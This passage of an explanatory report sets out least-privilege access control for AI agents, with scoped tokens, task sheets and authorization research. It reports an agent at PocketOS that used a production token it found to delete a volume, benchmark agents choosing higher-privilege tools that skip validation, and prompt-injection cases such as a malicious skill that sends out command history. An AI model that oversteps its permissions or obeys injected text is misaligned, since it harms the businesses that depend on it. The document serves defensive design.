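Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited in where they work. Abdelwahab's only suggestion for limiting which operations a token permits is OAuth access, which Railway designed for third-party apps. A token for the staging environment would presumably have stopped the deletion of a production volume. But if the web domains belonged to the production system, PocketOS would have needed a token that worked there, and that token might also have been able to delete the volume. In either case, a token that expired once the domain changes were finished would have protected the company, because it would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

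They also disagree about backups. Crane complained that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered the data, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (2026). The restoration took 30 minutes once Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, were in contact. The data apparently came back in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and Railway now delays deletions through the programming interface by 48 hours too.

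In a statement to Leib, Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions. According to Crane, nobody granted the agent that token. The agent's effective authority included the token, which was in a file it could read, so a review of the permissions PocketOS had deliberately given the agent would have missed the danger. Crane later accepted part of the blame, telling a critic that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, 2026).

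PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules. When Crane asked for an explanation after the deletion, the agent listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Many news stories led with this "confession". It is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whatever the cause. It does suggest that the rules were in the text the model was working from and did not prevent the deletion.

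### How often agents choose more access than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents use more access than a task requires, which a single case like PocketOS can't show. Its test, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, such as business, healthcare and databases. In each scenario, a user asks for something and the agent can choose among six tools, three ordinary and three with higher privileges. Any one of the six can complete the task alone. The language models Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 checked this, and human reviewers then discarded any scenarios that failed their own check. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested.

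In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager in the company's records. An ordinary tool updates the field through the personnel system, which validates and logs the change. A higher-privilege tool writes directly to the database, bypassing validation and logging.

The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The higher-privilege tools always work. The agent has five turns. Its choice of a tool t_h counts as over-privileged if

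∃ t_ℓ ∈ U with p(t_ℓ) < p(t_h)

where p is a tool's privilege level and U is the set of sufficient tools that the agent hasn't yet ruled out. In practice, this means that the agent used a higher-privilege tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. In October 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues) repeated the test on eight models, seven of them from the original.

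| Model | Over-privileged choices, Yang and colleagues | Over-privileged choices, rerun by Parkinson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43.4% | Not tested |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37.1% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3% | 38.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 31.8% | 18.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.5% | Not tested |
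| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5 | 8.6% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 1.5% |

The original figures for MiniMax, Grok, Gemini and GLM-5 come from adding up the paper's results for each type of risk. The two sets of results broadly agree on the larger models, but Llama's rate fell by more than three quarters, so a model's place in this table is not a good enough reason to choose it for a job. The two studies differed in decoding, tool order and model hosting.

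Most of the bad choices followed an error. GPT-5.2 went straight to a higher-privilege tool in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after one ordinary tool had failed and in another 35 after two had. In the rerun, Parkinson and colleagues also tested the three smallest models with tools that worked the first time. Qwen3-8B then used a higher-privilege tool in 8.1% of scenarios, compared with 56.6% when the ordinary tools failed at first. A second Qwen model showed a similar gap, while Llama's rate did not change. PocketOS's agent also hit an obstacle before it looked for more access, but it went further than any model in this test by finding a credential that nobody had offered it as a tool.

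The kind of excess privilege also mattered. Qwen3-8B chose a tool that bypassed a safety check in 87.1% of the scenarios that offered one, but it chose a tool that affected more users or records than necessary in only 37.4% of the scenarios that offered one. Most of the other models also chose this second kind of tool least often. If the pump maker's agents behaved the same way, removing a tool that skips invoice approval would be more urgent than removing one that updates several stock records at once.

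The low rates at the bottom of the table look better than they are. The official measure stops counting uses of higher-privilege tools once the agent has tried each ordinary tool, even though a second try would have worked. When Parkinson and colleagues counted every use, Kimi's rate rose from 18.0% to 87.3%. Claude's rose only to 7.9%, but largely because it gave up on tasks, completing just 19.9% of them. A company might well prefer an agent that stops to one that skips a safety check, but it would need someone to deal with the unfinished work.

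When the ordinary tools fail, many models will use an available tool that the company would rather they didn't. The agents in the test arguably did nothing wrong, since they were free to use all six tools, and a human buyer whose ordering screen had crashed three times might well ask an administrator to force the order through. That is a reasonable defence of the agents, but it doesn't help a company that didn't want the tool used. The test is also a simulation, with invented tools and tasks that end within five turns, so the rates don't predict how often a reorder agent would use such a tool at work.

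Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably stop it from choosing more access than a task needs. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety training method to two small models. Both became much less willing to carry out harmful requests, but the rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, cutting Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%.

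Instructions and labels also help. Parkinson and colleagues told the models to prefer the least privilege and labeled each tool's description with its privilege level. Qwen3.5-397B's over-privileged choices fell from 38.4% to 2.9%, but it still used a higher-privilege tool at some point in 39.3% of scenarios, down from 77.2%. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend the labels as a low-effort supplement to enforced limits.

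### Evidence from manufacturing, procurement and retail

There is little public evidence from the sectors where the pump maker's agents work, and much of the trade press coverage is hypothetical, including both examples here. An article on the legal commentary site Mondaq warns manufacturers that an agent could read duplicated demand data and order far too much stock. Least privilege wouldn't prevent that, because placing orders is the agent's job. SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain* describes how hidden instructions in an invoice or shipping manifest could make an agent change order volumes or approve a fraudulent transaction.

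The closest real case in retail is small. The OECD incident summary *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic let AI agents run vending machines in offices and newsrooms, where people persuaded them to give stock away. The losses came to more than $1,000. Removing unused permissions would have done little to help, because the agents were using a permission they needed to set prices.

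The nearest evidence for procurement comes from an experiment in which Microsoft and Arizona State University put hundreds of agents in a simulated online marketplace. The agents fell for scams and failed at comparison shopping, according to OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025). The security company Zscaler has also documented two real attack campaigns in which hidden text on malicious websites led agents to make unauthorised payments, and OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) records financial losses as a result. The 2026 summary doesn't identify any company's purchasing department among the victims.

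Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells security products for data and agents. Its headline count doesn't show how many cases involved factories, suppliers or shops.

More incidents may have occurred than the thin public record shows. A manufacturer whose agent ordered 5,000 unwanted bearings, for example, would have little reason to tell anyone. The PocketOS deletion is unusually well documented because the founder's post drew more than 6.8 million views and the hosting company answered it publicly.

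## Working out what each task needs

If the pump maker deletes every permission that nobody can justify, its reorder agent goes from 24 permissions to seven (the company's figures are still illustrative). But no ordinary task needs all seven. An agent ordering bearings doesn't need to cancel other orders, and one checking stock doesn't need to order anything. To cut access further, the company has to decide what each task needs.

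Working out which permissions a task needs is harder for agents than for ordinary software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) compares an agent with a phone app. The app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance, and anyone with the code can check whether the app uses them. With an agent, a person or a system has to predict which permissions each request will need.

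In one example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent only needs to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs to write. But by then it may have read text that an attacker put on the page. If software works out the new permissions from the whole conversation, the attacker's text could influence them. Clearing the conversation first would prevent this but throw away useful work.

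An action can therefore be right for one task and excessive for another. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied "skills", packages of instructions and code that people download to extend an agent. One skill, advertised as a way to graph the user's working hours, did so but also instructed the agent to collect the computer's command history and send a report to an outside Telegram account. Wu and colleagues count an action as over-privileged if the request doesn't authorise it, or if the task still succeeds without it. By this test, 6,590 of 68,312 skills (about 10%) contained over-privileged actions. In tests, their tool put conditions on those actions, which cut the number that ran by 88.56%, and every task still succeeded.

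The pump maker could apply the second half of that definition by replaying an old order in a test copy of the ERP system with one permission removed and checking whether the order still goes through. This would cover only the kinds of order that somebody thought to replay.

### Five levels of access

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can narrow an agent's access: the tools it can see, the individual call, the call's arguments (the values the agent fills in), the data that comes back, and what the agent passes to a sub-agent. The table uses the example of the reorder agent buying 200 bearings from an approved supplier, and each row adds one limit to those above it.

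| Level | Limit for this order (illustrative) | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tools visible | The model sees only "read stock", "read supplier" and "create purchase order" | The agent creates 50 orders |
| Single call | The ERP system accepts one new order, after a stock check | The order is for 9,000 motors |
| Arguments | The part must be this bearing, the quantity at most 200 and the supplier on the approved list | The agent reads bank details along with the prices |
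| Data returned | Supplier records arrive with prices and delivery times only | A helper agent receives all the reorder agent's permissions |
| Sub-agent | A helper that compares prices can read them and do nothing else | The agent picks a poor supplier from the approved list |

The tools available to an agent can change during a task. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first audits an agent's tools, then shows the agent only those its current step requires. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of a two-step plan to add up a cost and email the result. In the first step the agent has a calculator but no email tool, so a hidden instruction it reads during that step can't make it send anything. The component that writes the plan may need no tools.

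Many companies will be tempted to stop at this level because their software already supports it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of three common frameworks for building agents, found that all three can limit which tools are available, but none checks the arguments of each call by default. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in OAuth. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can check whether the agent may make transfers, but it never learns which amount and recipient the user approved. Finer scopes such as "transfer up to $500" help only a little, because an agent with a $100 task could still send $499.

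Limits on returned data require the most work from the ERP system's owner, who has to build a version of "read supplier" that leaves out the bank details. Rules about which calls the agent may make can't remove those details from what a call returns.

A sub-agent can receive too much authority because the main agent decides what to hand over. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that sets a ceiling on authority for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. When the agent later delegates work, it proposes what authority the sub-agent should get, which must fall within that ceiling. This doesn't fully solve the problem of agents influencing one another. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access to it, and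 that a helper can influence the agent that sent it through the results it returns. Parisel therefore recommends reviewing agents' permissions in combination, and treats any channel between two agents as running both ways.

### Rules written by people

The simplest way to set these limits is for somebody who knows the work to write them down. The company then trusts that person, and software enforces the rules without interpreting anything. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a version of this in which researchers supply a reviewed list of permitted actions and records for each task, and the model cannot write or add to the list.

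Written rules fail when the writer hasn't foreseen a task, and broad rules that cover every task do badly too. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) gave an office agent 20 tasks with files and email. The agent completed none of them under a fixed rule that forbade all changes, because every task involved writing something. A rule that forbade only deletion let it complete 12.2 tasks on average, but did not stop it from following an instruction, planted in a message, to forward confidential emails.

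Even careful writers of permission rules leave out access that people need. In a July 2026 paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan wrote permission limits for six departments of an invented company from its policy document, then had a language model write 600 realistic staff requests. Of these, 46 needed permissions outside the limits. Finance staff, for example, needed the issue tracker but had no access to it. Noyan widened the limits for some departments, clarified the policy for others, and regenerated the requests, after which only three fell outside the limits. The pump maker could find such gaps with less effort by collecting a month of real requests before it writes any rules.

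### Policies generated from the request

An AI office assistant may get requests that nobody has made before, so several research teams have a language model write the rules for each request and ordinary software enforce them. The important design choice is what the rule-writing model may read, since an attacker who can add text to its input can influence the rules.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, gives the rule-writing model the user's request and information that the developer has chosen to trust, such as file names and colleagues' email addresses, but never the contents of emails. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote a rule that forbade deleting email and allowed sending it only from the user, to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line. With Conseca, the agent completed an average of 12.0 of the 20 tasks, compared with 14.0 without restrictions.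 The agent refused to forward the confidential emails in every task except one, in which the user had asked it to do whatever the urgent emails requested.

Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two basic limits. The rules are only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants, and a model that can't read the emails can't predict what a task such as "do what my manager's email asks" will involve. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system with a similar trade-off. Its rule-writing model reads the agent's instructions, the user's objective and the list of available tools, but no information that arises during the task. It restricts an argument only when the objective itself determines the allowed values. If the reorder agent's task were to buy from "the cheapest approved supplier", it would leave the supplier's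 name unrestricted, because the agent has to look it up.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the rules change as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first, the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules that allow this. One of those messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which might lead the model to propose a rule allowing that too.

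Progent therefore passes each proposal to a solver, a program that settles logical questions by calculation. If P is the set of calls that the current rules allow and P′ is the set under the proposed rules, the solver checks whether

P′ ⊆ P

New rules that allow nothing beyond the old ones take effect at once, while any others need approval. Persuasive text can't make the solver give a wrong answer, but the solver also can't determine whether a wider set of rules is legitimate, so the approver must decide. In one set of tests, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

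Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of simulated attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. These are strong results, especially since every request for wider rules was approved automatically. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules cut the ASB rate to zero, which suggests that someone who knows the tools can still improve the rules. The AgentDojo tests also let the agent use non-sensitive, read-only tools in every task, so the 1.0% figure is better evidence of how well Progent controls what an agent does than of how well it limits what the agent reads.

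### Permission sets computed from the task

Once a system knows which calls a task will make, it can calculate the smallest set of permissions that covers them. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) do this in *MiniScope*, using the scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already offer. In its simplest form, the calculation is

minimise Σ wₛxₛ, subject to Σ xₛ ≥ 1 over the scopes that cover t, for every tool t in the plan

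Here xₛ is 1 if the system grants scope s and 0 if it doesn't, and wₛ is a weight that is higher for broader scopes. The solution covers every tool in the plan with the lowest total weight. Language models did worse when Zhu and colleagues asked them to make the same choice. Commercial models reached 70–83% optimality and open ones 20–34%. The calculation also revealed that six real products requested more access from users than they needed.

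A task can have more than one smallest set of permissions. Suppose the pump maker's ERP system offers one scope for reading stock and supplier prices and another for reading stock and the production plan. A task that only needs stock levels could use either. Neither scope contains the other, and both cover two kinds of record, so counting can't be used to choose between them. Somebody has to decide whether prices or production plans are more sensitive and set the costs accordingly. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studies this problem and notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their solution is unique.

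MiniScope also starts from a plan that the agent submits, though Zhu and colleagues don't trust the agent. If a hidden instruction has added "delete all emails" to the plan, MiniScope will calculate the smallest set of permissions for reading and deleting emails. Protection depends on the user, who has to approve each new permission and is supposed to notice that this one makes no sense. MiniScope also does nothing about misuse within a scope the user has granted.

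Sharma and colleagues go further with PAuth, which authorises an exact operation and its values. Every service in a task receives the user's request directly and independently works out which calls the task requires. If a user asks to pay a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, Chase works out that the task requires one payment to Citi for that amount. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it on the way. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 but stops one of $101 and asks the user. The same method could tie the reorder agent's order to the cheapest supplier on a signed price list, even though the request doesn't name that supplier.

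PAuth blocked all 634 unauthorised calls in a test with 100 tasks. It also let all 100 tasks run without asking the user, but only after Sharma and colleagues had reworded some of them. With the original wording, 71 ran without asking. The other 29 left something out or pointed to information elsewhere, as in "add her to the necessary channels". Staff at the pump maker write requests like that all the time, so the result with the original wording is probably the better guide to how often PAuth would interrupt them.

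PAuth doesn't trust the agent, but it relies on the user having read the task carefully, each service reporting its own data truthfully, and a language model at each service translating the request into code correctly. A wrong translation would usually block a legitimate call, because PAuth refuses any unexpected call. The tests changed the agent's calls but didn't plant malicious text in the request. Adoption may be the larger obstacle. The pump maker can't add PAuth to a supplier's or bank's system, although Sharma and colleagues suggest that a company could put a trusted program in front of services that don't support it.

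### A trained classifier

Noyan trains a small model to predict from a request's text which permissions it needs. The 600 requests from the invented company serve as the training and test data. A language model labelled each request with the permissions it needs, from a list of 15 that includes reading the database and sending email outside the company. Most requests need only two to four.

In September 2026, Noyan evaluated a system with three layers. The first, a role ceiling, sets the maximum permissions for an agent working for a given department. The second, a classifier based on RoBERTa-large (355 million parameters), estimates from the request how likely the task is to need each permission. The third, a set of forbidden combinations, then removes one permission from certain dangerous pairs, such as reading the database and making web requests. An agent gets a permission only if all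 three layers allow it.

The classifier needs more confidence to grant a riskier permission. In the setting Noyan recommends, the threshold is 0.8 for high-risk permissions, 0.6 for medium-risk ones and 0.4 for low-risk ones. The same three tiers determine how Noyan measures exposure. Each high-risk permission counts 3, each medium-risk one 2 and each low-risk one 1. The list has four, eight and three permissions in these tiers, so an agent that holds all 15 has an exposure of

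4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to read an uploaded list of customers, look up their accounts in the database and export the result as a file. The request needs one permission from each tier: reading the upload (tier 1), reading the database (tier 3) and exporting a file (tier 2). The table shows how the measure would score four possible decisions.

| Decision | Exposure left | Exposure removed | Does the task succeed? |
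|---|---|---|---|
| Grant exactly what the task needs | 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 | 25/31 = 80.6% | Yes |
| Also grant outside email (3) | 9 | 22/31 = 71.0% | Yes |
| Leave out the export | 4 | 27/31 = 87.1% | No |
| Grant nothing | 0 | 31/31 = 100% | No |

A system that grants nothing gets the best score on this measure, so the score means little without the share of tasks that lacked a permission they needed. Noyan makes the same point and reports both figures. The classifier was trained on 500 of the requests, and these results are for the other 100.

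| Layers in use | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 84.4% | 23% |

Limiting permissions by task rather than by role made a large difference. The starting point is an agent that holds all 15 permissions, but a company that already uses roles would start with less exposure. For such a company, the classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure left by the role ceiling.

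The 84.4% figure is also about as high as a working system could get. With the classifier alone, the average task kept permissions worth 4.89, of which 0.53 were over-grants. The average task therefore needed permissions worth at least 4.36, so a perfect system could have removed no more than about 86% of the exposure. Most of the room for improvement is in the 21% of tasks that the classifier denied a permission they needed.

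Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that such a system would be acceptable for use at work only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a needed permission and precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions) was at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. The recommended one had a precision of 0.915 but left more than 20% of tasks without a needed permission. Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from 2025, with six examples in place of training. At its most generous setting, it left 10% of tasks without a needed permission, but its precision was only 0.697.

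These figures are rough. With 100 test tasks, sampling error alone means the true rate of under-grants could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Noyan also checked the labels on 60 requests and found at least one mistake in 15% of them. Most of the mistakes left out a permission that the task needed, so the true rate of under-grants may be higher than 21%.

The rules against combining certain permissions had no effect, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan also tested the rules without the classifier, to simulate an attacker getting past it. They then reduced three departments' exposure by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the pair and lost it because the role ceiling also included the other. Noyan concludes that a system should apply these rules while the agent works, and block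 the second permission only once the agent has used the first. That seems right, but nobody has tested it on this system yet.

### Over-grants and under-grants

A company can reduce excess access by raising the confidence thresholds, but more tasks will then get too little access. When Noyan required a confidence of 0.8 for every permission, the average over-grant fell from 0.53 to 0.42 points of exposure, but the share of tasks with too little access rose from 21% to 27%. The most generous setting cut that share to 16% and raised the average over-grant to 0.97 points.

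Noyan prefers under-grants in principle, because they give an attacker nothing. But at an under-grant rate of 23%, about nine of the reorder agent's 40 daily orders would stop for lack of a permission. The purchasing team would soon ask for the old account back, so a company that sets its thresholds too strictly may end up with standing access again.

Some changes reduce both over-granting and under-granting. The permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all over-grants because it covered both harmless and sensitive data. Noyan also simulated a system in which a fixed list, rather than the classifier, determines who may send email outside the company. Precision rose from 0.915 to 0.940, and the share of tasks missing a permission they needed fell from 21% to 18%. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites another study in which leading models omitted permissions that a task needed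 and granted ones it didn't, so making a model stricter or more lenient can't fix both errors.

Noyan argues that better permissions would now help more than a better classifier. The evidence is suggestive, but both of the main models compared were small, and a stronger one might also make fewer mistakes.

The pump maker has an advantage over the company in Noyan's test because its agents do the same few kinds of work every day. People can write and review a set of permissions for each kind, and a model then only has to match each request to the right set. If the model picks the wrong set, the agent gets permissions that somebody has at least reviewed, though for another task. The agent usually can't finish the job with them, so people notice the mistake.

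### What withholding a credential prevents

Noyan's main argument for task-scoped access is that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however capable or deceptive it is. This is true of the withheld credential, and it gives task-scoped access an advantage over monitoring, which a deceptive agent might evade.

The argument assumes that the agent can't get the same power in another way. A system that worked out permissions perfectly would not have stopped PocketOS's agent from using the forgotten token it found. A company has to remove such credentials from the agent's reach before it can rely on withholding new ones.

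An attacker can also manipulate the classifier's decision. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier will grant too much access if someone has tampered with the task description. Suppose a buyer pastes a supplier's email into a request to the reorder agent, and the email says the order also requires an update to the supplier's bank details. The classifier would treat that update as part of the task. The role ceiling would still prevent the change if it excludes editing supplier records. The ceiling added almost nothing to the classifier's score in Noyan's test, but every request there was legitimate, and a ceiling matters most when a request is not. How well the three layers would withstand hostile requests is unknown.

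Withholding other credentials doesn't protect the ones a task needs, such as the reorder agent's permission to create purchase orders. Limits on arguments reduce the possible damage, but they can't ensure a good decision within the limits. The information behind a permitted action may also be out of date, as *Trust Is Not a Score* observes. If the agent checks the stock just before a delivery arrives, it can order another 200 bearings that the company doesn't need without exceeding its permissions.

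Some tasks also need more access as they proceed. Noyan gives the example of an agent that starts by reading a fault report, then has to inspect the code, and finally has to run it. A system that sets permissions from the original request alone will either grant too little access or grant everything the agent might need. It is safer to grant what the request clearly requires and have the agent ask for the rest.

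### A task sheet for pump 47

The pump maker can record these decisions on a single page for each kind of task. For example, the maintenance agent monitors pump 47, which supplies coolant to the factory's lathes. A foreman asks the agent to arrange for a technician to replace the pump's bearing. The agent has to confirm the fault, find a replacement bearing and open a work order.

**Task: replace the bearing on pump 47 (illustrative)**

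| Operation | Records | Quantity | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sensors and repair history | Pump 47, past 12 months | 30 reads | 20 minutes |
| Read spare-parts stock | The bearing listed for pump 47 | 5 reads | 20 minutes |
| Reserve a part | The same bearing | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Create a work order | Pump 47, bearing replacement only | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Ask the reorder agent to buy a part | The same bearing, if the store has none | 1 request for 1 bearing | 20 minutes |

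**Forbidden combinations**

- Reading a supplier's message and requesting a purchase
- Requesting a purchase and approving its invoice
- Opening a work order and recording the repair as finished
- Any operation on this sheet and sending commands to the pump's controller

The head of maintenance writes the sheet once for all bearing replacements. The foreman picks the pump from a menu, and software looks up the right bearing in the company's equipment register. Text from a supplier or sensor can't affect what the agent may do. The 20 minutes cover only the agent's work, since the technician doesn't need the agent's access to fit the bearing.

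If the store has no bearing in stock, the reorder agent gets its own sheet with the same limit of one bearing, which neither agent can raise. The maintenance agent's old role let it delete any work order in the plant, but its sheet for this task lets it create one.

The forbidden combinations apply to both agents together, so that they can't split a forbidden pair between them. The reorder agent therefore has to take its price from the supplier's record in the ERP system. If that price is out of date, a buyer or a separate process reads the new quotation and enters the figure.

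The sheet will sometimes be too narrow. If the technician opens the pump and also finds a worn shaft, the sheet doesn't allow the agent to reserve a replacement shaft.

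## Issuing access for one task and ending it

A task sheet has no effect until software enforces it. The pump maker's credential issuer enforces each sheet by turning it into a token that works for one task and expires soon afterwards. The company's times and quantities are again illustrative.

### One purchase order, from request to log entry

At 10:02 a buyer asks the reorder agent to order 200 bearings from supplier 212. The buyer picks the part, quantity and supplier from a menu, which creates a task record that the agent can read but not change. Within the agent, a language model writes tool calls, and the application, which is ordinary software, sends them.

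| Step (illustrative) | What happens | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The ERP system saves the buyer's choices as task 8841 and starts the agent | The part, quantity and supplier |
| Identity check | The application shows the issuer a certificate that identifies it as the reorder agent | Nothing |
| Policy decision | The issuer compares the request with task 8841 and the task sheet for purchase orders | Nothing |
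| Temporary credential | The issuer sends the application a token that expires at 10:05 | Nothing |
| Call | The model writes a "create purchase order" request, and the application attaches the token | Its own request, without the token |
| Check by the receiving system | The ERP system checks the token and compares the order with it | An order number, or a refusal and the reason |
| Expiry | The ERP system stops accepting the token | Nothing |
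| Log entry | The issuer and the ERP system each record what they did under the task number | Nothing |

The issuer relies on the task record because a hidden instruction could influence the agent's own description of the task.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model never see a credential. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A hidden instruction might get a model to repeat anything in the text it is processing, so keeping passwords out of that text prevents the model from revealing them. Songbo Bu, commenting on an IETF mailing list, adds that separating the component that uses credentials from the one that plans also helps if injected text confuses the planner, because the other component still has its own narrower rules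 to enforce.

The application holds the token, so an intruder there could steal up to three minutes of access to one order. The key that signs tokens stays with the issuer, because an intruder who found it in the application could sign new tokens at will, and the three-minute limit would be useless. The issuer is also easier to protect than the agent, because it never reads quotations or email. But anyone who takes over the issuer can sign a token for every system that trusts it, so the company has to guard the issuer more closely than any of its agents.

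When the order arrives, the ERP system confirms that the token carries the issuer's signature, is meant for the ERP system and hasn't expired. It then compares the order with the limits in the token. Microsoft advises every system to repeat such checks on each call instead of assuming that an earlier component did them. Surapani and colleagues point out that a valid token is not enough, because an agent can hold one and still attempt something that nobody delegated to it.

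A demonstration in Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) shows the value of a check outside the model. Okta, which sells access-management software, had an agent investigate a production server. The model reliably refused to read the server's password file. When asked to analyse a program's memory map, which sounded like ordinary forensic work, it agreed after a few attempts, but the server's access rules blocked it.

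An expiry time doesn't limit how often the agent can use a token, so the ERP system records the token's number after the first order and refuses a second order with the same token. The system's clock must also be accurate. If it were five minutes slow, the system would accept an unused three-minute token for eight minutes.

Microsoft recommends that the log entry include the agent, its role and scope, the record it used, the action, the person it acted for, the time, and a shared number (8841 in this case) that links entries in different systems. The log should contain the token's identifier rather than the token itself, because anyone who read the log could try to use the token.

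### What each building block contributes

The application needs to prove which program it is. A stored password would bring back the kind of secret that the company wants to remove, so the application uses a **workload identity**, which is an identity for a running program. An identity service checks facts about the program, such as which server it runs on and whether anyone has altered its software, then gives it a short-lived certificate, a signed statement that links the program's name to a cryptographic key. The service repeats the checks each time it renews the certificate. Booth and colleagues are considering SPIFFE, a widely used standard for workload identity, among other standards for NIST's project on agents. Kasselman and colleagues call fixed API keys an antipattern because such a key works for whoever has it, doesn't identify a program, and is usually long-lived and hard to replace.

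**Token exchange** lets the application trade proof of identity for a token that suits one system. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the request. The request can include one token for the buyer and another for the agent, and the issuer can then produce a new token that names both. If the application sends only the buyer's token, the new token names only the buyer, and the ERP system can't tell the agent from the person, just as if the agent had borrowed somebody's login.

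The request also names the systems and scopes the application wants. An application that asks for several scopes at several systems is asking for every scope at every system, so the pump maker's application requests a separate token for each system. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute. Short lifetimes matter because the exchange doesn't link the old token to the new one. If the company cancels the buyer's token at 10:03, the agent's token will normally keep working until it expires at 10:05.

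**Detailed authorization requests** can specify the quantity and supplier that an ordinary OAuth scope leaves out. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, RFC 9396) adds a field for such details, called "authorization_details". The pump maker can use it to carry the argument limits from its task sheet, but the ERP system still has to read the field and enforce those limits. If the system checks only the scope, the agent could use this token to order 9,000 motors.

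Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. **Holder-bound tokens** also require a secret key. Under RFC 9449, the application keeps a private key, and the issuer puts a fingerprint of the matching public key in the token. The application signs each call with the private key, so a thief who finds the token in a log can't use it. This doesn't stop an intruder who controls the application, because they can still get it to sign. It also doesn't stop misuse by a steered agent, which is the legitimate holder. RFC 9449 covers only HTTP, the protocol of the web, which much factory equipment doesn't use to send its data. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Enveloped Proof of Possession* (Ambekar, 2026), an early draft by one person, proposes a version that also works with MQTT, a messaging protocol that many sensors use.

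Some systems don't accept OAuth tokens. Cloud providers can exchange a workload identity for **temporary cloud credentials** to their own storage and databases, which suits the pricing agent if its sales data is in the cloud. For servers that people control by typing commands, an issuer can provide a **short-lived certificate**. In Okta's demonstration, the software issued a certificate for the session and created a temporary account on the server, then deleted the account when the session ended. Both methods control who can connect and for how long, but the permissions set on the cloud service or server determine what the agent can do once connected.

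The token for the bearing order would look like this. A real token stores times as a count of seconds, and the issuer's signature makes any later change to the contents detectable.

| Field | Value (illustrative) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Pump maker's credential issuer | Who signed the token |
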